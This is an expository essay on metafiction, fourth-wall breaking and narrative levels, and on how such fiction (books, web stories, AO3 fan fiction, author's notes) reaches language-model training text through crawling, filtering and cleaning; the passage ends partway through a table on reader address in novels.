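# Metafiction and fourth-wall breaking in the text that language models learn from

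## What are metafiction and the fourth wall, and what does a language model learn from text?

Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own status as fiction. For example, a narrator may remark that she invented the hero, or a character may complain about the chapter he is in. The fourth wall is the convention that characters do not know about the audience, the author or the medium, and metafiction often breaks it. Metafiction appears in novels, comics, fan fiction and games, so it also appears in the text that language models learn from. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. If many stories contain a narrator who talks to the reader, or a hero who knows he is in a book, a model can learn to predict these devices. The interesting question is when it predicts them and how strongly.

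### Fiction about fiction

Robert Scholes and William Gass introduced the word "metafiction" in separate essays in 1970, but the practice is far older. *Metanarration and Metafiction* (Neumann and Nünning, 2012) traces it from Homer through *Don Quixote* to Salman Rushdie. The paper also distinguishes metafiction from metanarration, which ordinary usage does not. Metafiction, in the paper's strict sense, is comment on the fact that a story is invented or constructed, such as "I made this man up." Metanarration is comment on the act of telling, such as "I will come back to this man later."

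A comment on the telling of a story is not evidence that the story is fiction, since a historian can honestly write "I will come back to this man later." Such comments don't have to spoil the illusion either. Neumann and Nünning observe that in nineteenth-century realist novels they mainly built trust between narrator and reader, while many novelists after 1950 used them to expose the fiction. English usage mostly applies "metafiction" both to comments on the telling and to comments on the story being fictional. This loose sense is convenient for a survey of many kinds of writing, as long as readers remember that a chatty narrator may not be subverting anything.

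Some metafiction also contains no explicit comment on being fiction. Werner Wolf, whose typology Neumann and Nünning summarise, separates telling from showing. A narrator or character can tell readers that the story is made up, or the writer can show it through contradictions and wild implausibilities. Searching for key phrases can find only explicit statements, so any count of metafiction that relies on it will be too low.

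### The fourth wall

The French philosopher Denis Diderot set out the convention of the fourth wall in two texts on the theatre. In 1757 he wrote that a performance should proceed as if the spectator did not exist. In 1758 he advised actors, in Tindemans's translation, to "imagine there is a big wall at the edge of the stage" and to act as if the curtain had never gone up. *Jeux avec le quatrième mur* (Marie, 2020) traces the idea to Italian Renaissance theory of painting, which held that figures on a canvas look real only if they seem unaware of being watched.

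Putting this into practice required a change in the seating, because until 1759 privileged spectators sat on the stage of the Comédie-Française. Critics scolded the actor Baron for sometimes turning his back on the audience. According to an account that Marie quotes, he did so only when he heard people on the benches behind him laughing and chatting, and he silenced them by addressing his lines to them. Once the benches were gone, an actor could turn his back on purpose. Marie insists that Diderot still wanted an audience, and wanted to move it more strongly by giving it the feeling of seeing without being seen.

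In his advice, Diderot mentions only a big wall. The phrase "fourth wall" was in use by 1807, when the English critic Leigh Hunt praised an actor for treating the stage as his own room, "of which the audience compose the fourth wall".

Outside the theatre the wall is harder to find. Semeijn, in *Breaking the fourth wall and (meta)fictional reference*, takes it to be the divide between the fictional world and the actual one, whatever the medium. In film it often sits where the camera stood, and moves when the camera moves. In a novel it has no location, and a character cannot look the reader in the eye. He can still say that he is in a novel, which breaks the wall just as well. (Semeijn treats such a line as two statements at once, nonsense within the story and true outside it.)

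### Narrative levels and the crossings between them

We need names for the layers of a story to say exactly which boundary a remark crosses. The French theorist Gérard Genette supplied the standard set in 1972, and the handbook entry *Narrative Levels* (2014) explains how they fit together. Suppose a woman called Ruth misses the last train, and a ticket inspector in the waiting room tells her a story about a thief in a luggage van.

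| Level | Who belongs there | A sentence at that level |
|---|---|---|
| The real world | The author and the reader | "I wrote the Ruth story on holiday," the author says in an interview. |
| The telling (extradiegetic) | The narrator and whoever the narrator addresses | "I will tell you how Ruth missed her train." |
| The events told (intradiegetic) | Ruth and the inspector | Ruth reached the platform as the doors closed. |
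| A tale within the events (metadiegetic) | The thief | The thief lay down among the trunks. |

Genette's terms come from "diegesis", the world in which a story takes place. The "meta" in "metadiegetic" can be misleading, because it means only that one story lies inside another. The inspector's tale is metadiegetic, for example, but it isn't a story about stories.

The top row of the table adds a real-world level to Genette's scheme. His outermost level belongs to the narrator, who is a voice in the text and need not share the author's name, opinions or century. Bell (2016), in *‘I felt like I’d stepped out of a different reality’*, argues that leaving out the real world causes problems. Jonathan Coe appears at the end of his own novel *The Terrible Privacy of Maxwell Sim* and talks to the hero about writing it. In an analysis by levels, this Coe has to be a fictional narrator who steps down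 one level. Bell objects that readers are supposed to take him for the Jonathan Coe who wrote the book. She prefers to speak of worlds instead of levels, and to treat the Coe in each world as a counterpart of the other. Her point seems right for cases like this one, and keeping a real-world level in the scheme is the simplest way to allow for it.

Genette called a crossing between narrative levels metalepsis. The handbook entry *Metalepsis* (2016) quotes his definition, which covers any intrusion into the world of the story by the narrator or the person the narrator addresses. It also covers characters intruding into a tale told inside the story, and the same movements in reverse. Marie-Laure Ryan later divided metalepsis into two types.

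Rhetorical metalepsis, in her words, "opens a small window that allows a quick glance across levels". It lasts only a few sentences and leaves the boundary between levels intact. Balzac does this when he pauses to explain something to the reader while a churchman climbs a hill in Angoulême, as though the climb and the explanation were happening at the same time. In Ruth's story, the narrator might write, "While Ruth waits, let me describe the station."

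In ontological metalepsis, the levels of a story mix, and characters or narrators can cross between them. For example, the narrator walks into the waiting room and sells Ruth a ticket. In Woody Allen's published story "The Kugelmass Episode", a professor hires a magician to get him into *Madame Bovary*. In Flann O'Brien's novel *At Swim-Two-Birds*, a fictional novelist's characters check into his hotel to torture him.

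A rough test for telling ontological from rhetorical metalepsis is whether anyone crosses the boundary between narrative levels or only speaks across it. Some cases are hard to classify this way. The narrator of George Eliot's *Adam Bede* invites the reader to come along into a clergyman's study. Nobody goes anywhere, yet Monika Fludernik classes the passage as ontological, while admitting that the crossing is an illusion. Characters who know that they are fictional are also hard to classify. Wolf gives this "impossible" knowledge its own category, epistemological metalepsis, while another theorist, Julian Hanebeck, puts it next to the rhetorical kind. Hanebeck's placement fits the test better, since a character who mentions the reader has not crossed the boundary.

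Metalepsis and breaking the fourth wall overlap but are not the same. In Woody Allen's film *The Purple Rose of Cairo*, a character leaves a cinema screen and joins a woman in the audience. This is metalepsis because he crosses from one fictional world into another, but Semeijn does not count it as breaking the fourth wall because both the screen and the woman are inside the film.

### Four forms

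Four forms cover most of what follows from these definitions in actual writing. They differ in who is speaking and from where.

Reader address is a narrator's remark to the reader, as in "You will have guessed, dear reader, that no other train was coming." It is nearly always rhetorical and often only metanarration.

Character awareness is a character's stated knowledge that it or its world is fictional. In John Dickson Carr's *The Hollow Man*, the detective Gideon Fell justifies a lecture on locked-room mysteries by saying, "Because we're in a detective story".

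The author can also appear in the story, as Coe does in his own novel, or comment on it as its maker. A milder example than Coe's would be "I could have let Ruth catch her train, but then I would have had nothing to write." This differs from addressing a "dear reader" because the author claims power over the events, not just an audience.

The fourth form is paratext that mixes with the story. Paratext is Genette's word for what surrounds a text and presents it to the public, such as the author's name, a title, a preface or notes. Genette (1991), in *Introduction to the Paratext*, describes it as a threshold and admits that one cannot always tell whether a given piece belongs to the text. The layout of a printed novel usually makes this clear, but the layout of a web page may not. Szczepaniak (2024), in *The differences between author's notes on FanFiction.net and AO3*, explains that writers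 on the site FanFiction.net upload their notes in the same file as the chapter. The result can look like this: "Author's note: sorry this is late, I had exams! Ruth reached the platform as the doors closed." A preface on its own page doesn't break the story's illusion, and even here the writer may not intend any effect, but the same stream of text now contains both the real world and the events of the story.

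### What a language model learns from text

A language model receives only one stream of text, which it processes as a sequence of tokens, or short chunks of characters. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare name may take several. The model uses the tokens so far to assign each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Ruth ran onto the", it might give "platform" a high probability, "pitch" a lower one and "because" almost none.

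During training, the model does this on existing text, where the next token is already known. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. For a large current model, it repeats this step over trillions of tokens. To write something new, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

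This procedure doesn't refer to narrators or characters, and the model gets no labels marking the apology about exams as part of the real world and the closing doors as part of the story's events. The difference still matters for prediction, because an apology for lateness is much more likely after the words "Author's note" than in the middle of Ruth's dialogue. Training reinforces internal distinctions that improve the model's predictions, so a model can learn to treat the levels differently without being taught narrative theory.

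The pretraining corpus is the large body of text used in this first stage. It typically includes web pages, books and computer code, in proportions that the developer chooses. A base model, which has been pretrained but not trained as an assistant, continues the document it is given. Given the opening of Ruth's story, it will probably produce more of the story, but it may also produce a reader's comment or the start of the next chapter, because these follow stories on the web.

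Most people use only chat-tuned models. Developers make these by training a base model further, on sample conversations and on judgements of which answers are better, until it answers users as an assistant. Given the same opening, a chat-tuned model may respond with a polite offer to continue the story, or with a tidy ending. The further training shifts the model's probabilities, sometimes a great deal, so its output alone is poor evidence of what its corpus contained.

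### Priors and cues

A prior is the probability that a model gives to some kind of continuation before the text at hand supplies specific evidence for it. For example, the people at the next table in a restaurant are very unlikely to burst into song at any given moment. But if the lights go down and a waiter brings out a cake with lit candles, anyone who knows the custom expects singing within seconds. Singing in restaurants is still rare overall, so someone who knew only the overall rate would be surprised by it even after seeing the cake.

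Metafictional devices plausibly behave in the same way. Characters in fiction seldom mention that they are in a story, but readers of a Deadpool comic expect him to, because the Marvel character is famous for talking to them. His name on the cover is a cue, meaning a feature of the text so far that raises or lowers the probability of a metafictional continuation. Genre can also be a cue. According to work cited in *Metalepsis*, crossings between levels are more likely in comic and fantastic genres than in tragedy or lyric poetry, and more likely in postmodern writing than in realism. The cue is often in the paratext. Genette reads the word "novel" on a title page as a request to treat the book as a novel.

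So a prior is always relative to a point in a text. Before any text, the probability a model assigns to a character knowing he is fictional should be very low. After the label "Deadpool fan fiction" it should be much higher, and that higher probability is then the prior that the first line of the story updates. A claim that a model "has a strong prior" for breaking the fourth wall is incomplete unless it names the context.

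The number is also hard to find in practice. A model assigns probabilities to individual tokens, but a writer can express a hero's realisation that he is in a book in countless different sentences. The usual method is to have the model continue the same opening many times and count how often the device appears. The count depends on the opening and on whether the model is base or chat-tuned.

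## How much of the training text is fiction, and where does it come from?

Fiction is a small part of the text that language models learn from. In a detailed public breakdown of a cleaned web crawl, creative writing, including poems and song lyrics, makes up about 2% of the text. Collections of whole books add more, but most developers do not say which books they use. No published study appears to have counted metafiction in a pretraining corpus. For now, the best available approach is to trace how stories get into a corpus and what happens to them on the way.

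### Books

BookCorpus, from 2015, was a collection of about 11,000 free e-books by unpublished authors. Google trained its early language model BERT on BookCorpus and Wikipedia, and *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares versions of BERT trained with and without novels. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), the training data for the first of Meta's Llama models included Project Gutenberg, a library of books that are mostly out of copyright, and Books3, which consisted largely of pirated copies of newer books.

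The same paper says it is widely known that Meta's Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude models trained on LibGen, a very large pirate library. It cites a count of LibGen's fiction that lists 66,000 books from before 2000 and 680,000 from after.

The age of these books affects the kind of metafiction they are likely to contain. Gutenberg's novels come largely from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when narrators often commented on their own telling and, as Neumann and Nünning observed, mostly did so to build trust. By the count above, about nine-tenths of LibGen's fiction is from this century, so it may have fewer "dear readers" and more characters who joke about being in a story. Most of it is probably not experimental, though, because LibGen's leading fiction publishers are large commercial houses such as HarperCollins and Penguin Random House.

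GPT-5 has learned to imitate at least one metafictional novelist. When asked for an impression of Ben Lerner, an American novelist whose narrators sometimes discuss the book they are writing, it produced a narrator who addressed the reader and described doing so as "a kind of fiction about the possibility of address". *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026), which reports this response, concludes that ChatGPT undoubtedly trained on Lerner's own writing. That is likely, but the imitation alone doesn't prove it, because reviews and interviews also quote Lerner and describe his style.

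It is harder to find out what developers use now. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot know whether a given text was in a proprietary model's training data. This is also true of most models that anyone can download. Developers still seem to want books. *AI Fiction in the Wild* mentions reports that Meta considered buying the publisher Simon & Schuster just for the training data.

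The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a fully open developer, has published the pool of text it considered for the first stage of training its Olmo 3 7B model. The pool seems to include no collection of novels. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* lists 9.31 trillion tokens, of which 8.14 trillion come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest is academic documents, code, mathematics, Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Ai2's earlier corpus, Dolma, had separate sections for Project Gutenberg and for posts from the discussion site Reddit, but the new pool lists neither. Almost all the fiction in the pool must therefore come from web pages.

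### Stories in a web crawl

Common Crawl does not label its pages by type, so nobody can look up how many of them are stories. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned portion of about 200 billion tokens with WebOrganizer, which gives every page one of 24 topics (what the page is about) and one of 24 formats (what kind of page it is).

Labelling that much text with a large language model would have cost too much, so the researchers had Llama 3.1 405B label about 100,000 pages and trained a far smaller model to reproduce its labels. On pages the large model labelled with high confidence, the small one assigned the same format 92% of the time overall and about 80% of the time in the worst category. The shares below are therefore approximate, especially for small categories.

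| Category | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM-fasttext filter | Mixture tuned to two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing (format) | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Comment Section (format) | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Literature (topic) | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| Games (topic) | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% | 1.6% |

Only the first row comes close to measuring fiction. WebOrganizer defines Creative Writing as a short story, chapters from a novel, a poem or song lyrics. Literature is a topic that covers literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy, while an excerpt from a novel about a first date belongs under Social Life. Games covers video games, board games and gambling, including poker advice, so most of it is probably not fiction. The rows shouldn't be added together, because every page has both a topic and a format and could be counted twice.

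The 1.9% leaves out some fiction too. WebOrganizer labels each page with only its most prominent format, and it treats any discussion forum with multiple posts as a Comment Section. A role-playing game that people write together on a forum would probably get that label. A novel serialised on a blog could count as a Personal Blog, the largest format at 22.9%.

### What quality filters do to fiction

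After basic cleaning, many developers run a quality filter, a program that scores each page, and keep the highest-scoring pages. Wettig and colleagues tested two well-known filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores them for resemblance to a reference collection that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

FineWeb-Edu lowers the share of creative writing from 1.9% to 1.3%, while DCLM-fasttext raises it to 5.4%. In both cases the researchers kept only about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, so FineWeb-Edu keeps about a tenth of the creative writing and DCLM-fasttext a little over 40%. The choice between the two filters therefore changes the amount of fiction in the corpus about fourfold, and a developer may well make that choice without considering fiction.

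For the last column of the table, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures of formats, and did the same for topics. They used the results to predict which mixture would do best on two standard tests: MMLU, which tests knowledge of the world, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking for the right ending to a short text. The predicted best mixture of formats contained just 0.3% creative writing. The researchers warn that such predictions are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models. Still, the predictions suggest that a developer who cared only about these two tests would have little reason to keep stories.

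### How much narrative is there, and of what kind?

A format label can identify a page as a story, but it doesn't show how the story works. In February 2026, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* reported that no study had investigated exactly how much narrative text pretraining data contain. In June, *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) filled part of that gap with a study of Dolma.

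The researchers took three-sentence passages from twelve of Dolma's sources, including web pages, news, Wikipedia, Reddit and Project Gutenberg. Human annotators rated 400 of the passages, then a language model, Gemma 4, rated tens of thousands more. The researchers trained two small classifiers on Gemma 4's ratings and used them to score about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents.

The ratings cover eleven dimensions in three groups:

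- **Agency:** how far a passage presents events through a character's eyes (which the study calls focalization), and how central emotion, thought, change and conflict are to it.
- **Setting:** how concrete the language is, how firmly the passage places the reader in a time and a place, and how much sensory detail it has.
- **Events:** whether one event follows another in time, and whether one causes or enables another.

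Reddit and Gutenberg had similar profiles, with high scores for focalization and conflict and lower scores for placing the reader in time. Wikipedia had the opposite profile. Among formats, creative writing scored high on focalization, but so did personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections.

That result shows why narrative should not be treated as another word for fiction. A newspaper report of an assault case in Norwich, presumably true, scored close to the top of one of the study's summary scales. The study also can't be used to estimate what share of Dolma is narrative, because three-quarters of its passages were deliberately drawn from those that an earlier classifier had marked as likely stories.

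Passages from documents in the creative writing format also varied about as much as the whole sample, and passages from Reddit varied slightly more. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants more of a certain kind of storytelling has to select for it within these categories. Simply adding more Reddit text would bring in more inner life but little scenery. They have not yet tested whether this changes what a model writes.

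For metafiction, the study's main limitation is its choice of dimensions. None of the eleven covers reader address, character awareness or any other kind of self-reference. This is slightly odd, because the study's definition of narrative includes a narrator who tells the story, yet none of the ratings is about the narrator as a teller. Adding "as you will have guessed, dear reader" to a passage might hardly change its scores.

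### Could someone count the metafiction?

Johnson and colleagues have released their passages, so another team could count how many address the reader. Each passage is three sentences, long enough to catch a narrator's aside but often too short to show whether a character knows he is fictional. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides site-level statistics for 96 snapshots of Common Crawl and the web addresses in three training corpora. With these, a researcher could at least count pages from well-known fiction sites.

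Even a rough count would be useful, because metafiction can be a tiny share of a corpus and still amount to a lot of text. Suppose, using an invented figure, that one in every thousand tokens of creative writing belongs to a metafictional passage. With creative writing at 1.9% of the crawl, metafiction would make up about two in every 100,000 tokens. If the same shares held for the 8.14 trillion web tokens in Ai2's pool, the pool would contain roughly 150 million tokens of metafiction, equivalent to more than a thousand novels. A model could learn the devices well from that much text and still give them a very low probability in most contexts.

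### The Archive of Our Own

The Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit fan fiction site, is the best-documented case of a fiction site ending up in training data. Fan fiction writers often talk to their readers in text around the story.

Early works on the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own (AO3) entered the training text through Common Crawl. In *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, the Organization for Transformative Works, which runs the site, says it learned that Common Crawl's dataset included AO3. In December 2022 the organisation added code asking Common Crawl not to collect the site again. It also limits how fast visitors can download pages, and suggests that worried writers make their works visible only to registered users. It does not try to block all automated collection, because that would also block search engines and the Wayback Machine, which preserves old web pages. The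 organisation cannot remove works from existing copies, so a developer who uses an older snapshot of Common Crawl can still get whatever was collected before the request.

In November 2024, AO3 announced that it had passed 14 million works. A few months later, someone using the name nyuuzyou copied most of them by going through the site's identification numbers from 1 to 63,200,000 and taking every work that was open to the public. *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, nyuuzyou's description of the resulting dataset, gives its size as approximately 12.6 million works.

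Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, an article on a wiki about fan culture, reports that news of the scrape broke on 15 April 2025. By 23 April, Hugging Face, the platform that hosted the dataset, had deleted or disabled it and several of nyuuzyou's other datasets in response to copyright takedown notices. By then nyuuzyou had also uploaded the data to a Chinese platform and a personal website in Russia. The Chinese copy disappeared within hours, but the Russian one stayed up, and nyuuzyou filed a counterclaim against the takedown. The data therefore remained available after the takedown, though this does not show that any developer trained a model on it.

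By October 2025 AO3 had more than 16 million works, and its home page counter showed 17,880,000 around the start of July 2026. Keaten (2026), in *Fans cheer as popular online platform for spinoff stories nears full return*, reports that people created nearly 2.6 million works there in 2025.

The latest episode began on 29 October 2026, when the site went offline after a security incident. It came back on 15 November with about 18 million works. Readers quickly pooled their saved copies in shared online folders, while others put up mirror sites (Minkel, 2026, *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction’s Deep Divisions*). One clone, ao3.life, had been repackaging stories and selling audiobooks of them. It closed after writers sent 2,000 takedown notices in a single day (Cole, 2026, *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It*).

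Copies like these weaken whatever protection the December 2022 request gave. The request covers only AO3's own pages, so a crawler that follows it could still collect the same story from a mirror.

### What cleaning does to notes, comments and chapter breaks

A web page goes through several programs before a model trains on it. For the WebOrganizer corpus, Wettig and colleagues started with 1.64 trillion tokens, and cleaning removed about seven-eighths of them, leaving 200 billion.

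The first program extracts plain text from the page's code. An author's note that might appear on screen in a shaded box above the chapter becomes just another paragraph, and only words such as "Author's note" set it apart from the story. Comments may be kept or dropped, depending on how much of the page the extractor treats as content. Johnson and colleagues found that Dolma's documents often still included navigation menus and other boilerplate after extraction.

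Simple rules then remove noisy text, such as text whose words are unusually long or repeat too often. These rules can damage a story's structure. A rule that deleted one-word lines would remove the heading "Prologue" but keep "Chapter Twelve". A rule that deleted lines without letters would remove the row of asterisks that many writers put between scenes, leaving nothing to mark the change of scene.

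Deduplication then removes repeated text. Its effect on notes depends on whether it compares whole documents or deletes individual paragraphs that mostly repeat word sequences from earlier text. Many fan fiction writers open with a stock disclaimer, such as "I do not own these characters and make no money from this story." Paragraph-level deduplication could delete nearly every copy of that sentence, but it would keep "Sorry this is late, I had exams!" if the rest of the note was unusual enough. The resulting training text would contain fewer standard disclaimers than fan fiction itself does, and relatively more personal remarks. Whole-document deduplication would leave the disclaimers attached to their stories.

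Crawlers also split up long stories, because many fiction sites give each chapter its own page and a crawler saves each page as a separate document. A note thanking readers for their comments on chapter eleven can therefore appear without chapter eleven. Training then splits the documents into sequences. Wettig and colleagues used sequences of 2,048 tokens, or around 1,500 words, so their models could not connect a note at the top of a long chapter with that chapter's ending. Developers of large current models use much longer sequences, which reduces this problem.

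People who build a dataset from a single site can more neatly separate a story from the text around it. According to nyuuzyou's dataset card, the 2025 AO3 dataset had one field for the main text and others for information such as the title, fandom, characters and warnings. The card lists no field for notes or comments. If nyuuzyou left them out, a model trained on this dataset would learn a good deal about fan fiction but miss much of the conversation between writers and readers.

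### Stories written by machines

Some of the fiction on the web now comes from language models. When the Organization for Transformative Works published its statement on scraping, AO3's rules did not forbid works made with AI tools, and the organisation considered them part of what it should preserve. Many writers objected. The Verge's *The fanfiction community is at war with AI* describes a group of fans who set out in mid-2026 to expose authors who used AI, using detection methods that the article calls questionable.

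Machines also write some of the text around the stories. Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* (2025) reports a surge of chatbot comments under fan fiction. Many of them accuse the human author of using AI, often to advertise another AI tool. A crawler that collects such a page may get a human-written story along with chatbot comments posing as a reader's.

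All of this is hard to quantify. Measuring the machine-written share of a crawl requires a reliable way to tell machine prose from human prose, and the dispute among fans shows how easily people confuse the two. Filtering could also make the share in a training corpus quite different from the share on the web. For example, DCLM-fasttext favours pages that resemble conversations with GPT-4, so it may well favour stories written by a chatbot.

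Fiction also enters training text through chat logs. People publish their conversations with chatbots, and some of these contain fiction, which *AI Fiction in the Wild* studies using public data. These logs have their own narrative levels. A user asks for a story about Ruth, the chatbot tells it, and then the chatbot steps outside the story to ask whether the user would like a happier ending. In crawled text, that machine-written question works much like an author's note.

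## How do narrators in books address readers and comment on their own telling?

In printed novels, it is usually the narrator who steps outside the story. A narrator may only pause to explain something, or may go as far as giving the reader a part in the plot. The milder forms are much more common, and most give no hint that the story is fiction.

### Pausing the story

In *Metalepsis*, the narrative theorist John Pier calls Balzac's sentence about a churchman climbing a hill in Angoulême "minimal" metalepsis. Only the word "while" joins the telling to the events, and the sentence doesn't mention a reader. Sentences of this kind typically use "while" with a character's action, often in the present tense, followed by a verb of telling such as "explain" or "describe".

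### Naming the reader

Charlotte Brontë's *Jane Eyre* (1847) contains probably the best-known reader address in English: "Reader, I married him." "Reader" is a vocative, a noun used to address someone directly. Claridge (2025), in *The reader in the text across time and genres*, describes the line as breaking through the barrier between the inside and the outside of the story world. In terms of narrative levels, though, the break is small, because Jane is telling her story ten years after the wedding. She and the reader she addresses are both at the level of the telling, while the younger Jane who married belongs to the events.

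Jane goes further when she is waiting for Mr Rochester to return. She says, "Stay till he comes, reader", and promises that the reader will hear her secret then. The reader has to wait with her, so the address links the telling to the events, as Balzac's "while" does.

Most novelists are less direct. In the fiction from 1710 to 1920 that Claridge studied, only 13% of the uses of "reader" are vocatives. Another 78% are in the third person, as in "the reader will have guessed", and the rest describe characters who read. The third-person remarks often remind readers of an earlier chapter or hint at a later one. Some show concern for the reader's feelings. In *Ivanhoe*, for example, Walter Scott's narrator cuts short a description of torture because it would be cruel to make the reader go through the rest.

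A narrator can also address the reader to make a story seem true. In Griffith's novel *The Triumvirate* (1764), the narrator asks "Mr. Reader" for permission to offer "a further proof of the authenticity of these memoirs". So although the word "reader" is a good sign that a narrator is thinking about an audience, it doesn't reliably show that the narrator is admitting the story is fiction.

### Essays and instructions

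Henry Fielding begins each of the eighteen books of *Tom Jones* (1749) with an essay that pauses the story, often to discuss how to write a book like this one. Monika Fludernik calls this kind of comment "general metanarration", as Neumann and Nünning report, to distinguish it from a narrator's remarks on his own story. Fielding tells readers who find the essays dull to start each book at its second chapter. He typically writes "we" and "our reader", refers to other chapters, and flatters the reader a little. In *Amelia*, he leaves a character's worries for "the sagacious reader" to guess, and adds that he may explain them later in case the reader can't.

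William Thackeray's narrator in *Vanity Fair* also invents readers and argues with them. A "carping reader" asks why women dislike Amelia when the girls at her school loved her. The narrator calls him "my dear sir" and answers that the only man at the school was the old dancing master, so the girls had no reason to quarrel over men. The imaginary reader has his own lines here, but he speaks with the narrator, outside the story. Thackeray closes the novel by putting his characters back in their box as puppets. This ending is metafiction in the strict sense because it presents the characters as things that someone made and operated.

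The narrator of Laurence Sterne's *Tristram Shandy* gives his readers orders. Tristram sends a reader he calls "Madam" back to reread a chapter because she missed a clue, and he talks to the other readers until she returns. He answers another reader's ignorant question with "Read, read, read, read". He asks someone to shut the door, and he leaves a blank page for readers to draw the woman his uncle Toby loves.

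The narrator of *Tristram Shandy* tells readers to turn back a chapter, draw on a blank page and shut the door. A real reader can do the first two, but the door exists only in the story. Such passages can be found by looking for imperatives used with "Sir" or "Madam" and references to pages and chapters. A plain-text copy of the novel can keep the invitation to draw but may lose the blank page.

Tristram constantly comments on his own difficulties as a writer. At one point he loses his way and announces, "I begin the chapter over again." Neumann and Nünning point out that a large amount of such comment creates the illusion of a particular person talking. Readers may therefore still believe in Tristram even if they stop believing in the plot.

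### Claiming control of the plot

Denis Diderot told actors to imagine a wall between themselves and the audience, but the narrator of his novel *Jacques the Fatalist* speaks directly to the reader. Early on, the narrator boasts that he could make the reader wait years for the story of Jacques's loves. He asks what would stop him from marrying off Jacques's master and making him a cuckold, or shipping Jacques to the islands.

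The narrator of Diderot's *Jacques the Fatalist* boasts that he can do whatever he likes with Jacques, and so claims to cause the events that he had seemed only to report. Fludernik calls this authorial metalepsis. Her example is saying that Virgil "has Dido die", which makes the poet responsible for a death that he only relates. Conditional phrases such as "I could" and "what would stop me" mark the device. Diderot's narrator also insists that he is sticking to the truth rather than writing a novel, and that a novelist would have made more of his material.

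### Making the reader a character

Italo Calvino's *If on a winter's night a traveler* (1979) opens, "You are about to begin reading Italo Calvino's new novel". At first "you" could be anyone holding the book, and the narrator gives advice on finding a comfortable position. Then "you" becomes a particular man, who discovers that his copy is faulty, takes it back to the shop and meets a woman there whom he eventually marries.

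The reader has moved from the telling into the events, which makes this an ontological metalepsis. Fludernik's category for cases that involve the reader in this way includes second-person narration and a story by Julio Cortázar in which a character in a novel almost kills the man reading it. The sign of such a metalepsis is "you" as the subject of verbs that advance the plot, as in "you go back to the shop".

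Second-person fiction need not be metafictional, however. In Jay McInerney's *Bright Lights, Big City*, "you" is the hero from the first page, and the narrator doesn't suggest that "you" is also the person reading the book. "You" can also mean people in general. Kirilloff (2018), in *‘This, reader, is no fiction’*, quotes a passage from Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* in which "your knife is slippery" and you work "like mad". Sinclair is describing what happens to meat-packers, although the pronoun makes readers imagine holding the knife. So "you" is a much more ambiguous cue than "reader", even without counting games, which use it for the player.

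### Engaging and distancing narrators

Addressing the reader can serve opposite purposes, and *Toward a Theory of the Engaging Narrator* (Warhol, 1986) proposes a way to tell them apart. An engaging narrator says "you" rather than "the reader", assumes that this "you" sympathises with the characters, claims that the characters are real and points out parallels with real life, in order to make actual readers care about actual suffering. A distancing narrator keeps readers aware that they are reading a story.

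Warhol later reduced the definition to two tests in a reply to the critic Cynthia Bernstein, published under the heading *Engaging Narrators*. The tests are whether actual readers can take "you" to mean themselves and whether the narrator avoids drawing attention to the fictional frame.

Harriet Beecher Stowe's narrator in *Uncle Tom's Cabin* asks the "men and women of America" whether slavery is "a thing to be trifled with". This passes both tests because Stowe's first American readers were the people she named, slavery was a real institution, and the question doesn't refer to the book as a book. The answer to Warhol's question about "you" would be less clear for a reader in Norway today.

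Nathaniel Hawthorne's narrator in *The House of the Seven Gables* places the reader in a room with a motionless judge, who is in fact dead: "You must hold your own breath, to satisfy yourself whether he breathes at all." Bernstein cited this passage as engaging because "you" brings narrator and reader closer together. Warhol replied that it was a perfect example of distancing, and it fails two of her tests for engaging address. Actual readers know they are holding a book, not sitting in the judge's room, so the sentence reminds them that the room is fictional.

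Lilian Furst raised a similar objection in *The Engaging Narrator*, using passages in which Balzac's narrator invites "you" to compare the rooms of a boarding house or enter a shop. Warhol gave her the same answer. They disagree about a psychological question, whether putting readers at the scene draws them in or reminds them that they aren't there. In their letters, the critics rely on argument and offer no evidence from a sample of readers. Bernstein and Furst may well be right about the effect, since people who read novels are used to imagining themselves in other places.

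Warhol also concedes that George Eliot, one of her main examples of an engaging novelist, does what Hawthorne does when the narrator of *Adam Bede* tells the reader to put their face to a farmhouse window and look in. She argues that Eliot's other remarks to the reader outweigh this one. That makes her distinction more useful for describing a narrator over a whole novel than for labelling a single sentence.

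In *Gendered Interventions* (1989), Warhol argues that men's narrators in mid-nineteenth-century realist novels were generally more distancing and women's more engaging. Victorian women could rarely speak in public, so they used novels to make the kind of appeal men made from pulpits. Kirilloff's count of reader address in 2,000 novels partly supports Warhol's distinction. Men addressed readers more often and were more likely to call them "reader", while women were more likely to say "you". But counting pronouns can't establish how many narrators were engaging, because "you" isn't always engaging, as Hawthorne's use of it shows.

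### How often novelists addressed readers

Claridge searched a corpus of 34.3 million words for the singular "reader" and sorted the 3,039 results by hand. The corpus includes plays, letters and non-fiction as well as novels. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Period | "Reader" per million words | Share that are vocatives | Vocatives per million words |
|---|---|---|---|
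| 1710–1780 | 120 | 7% | about 8 |
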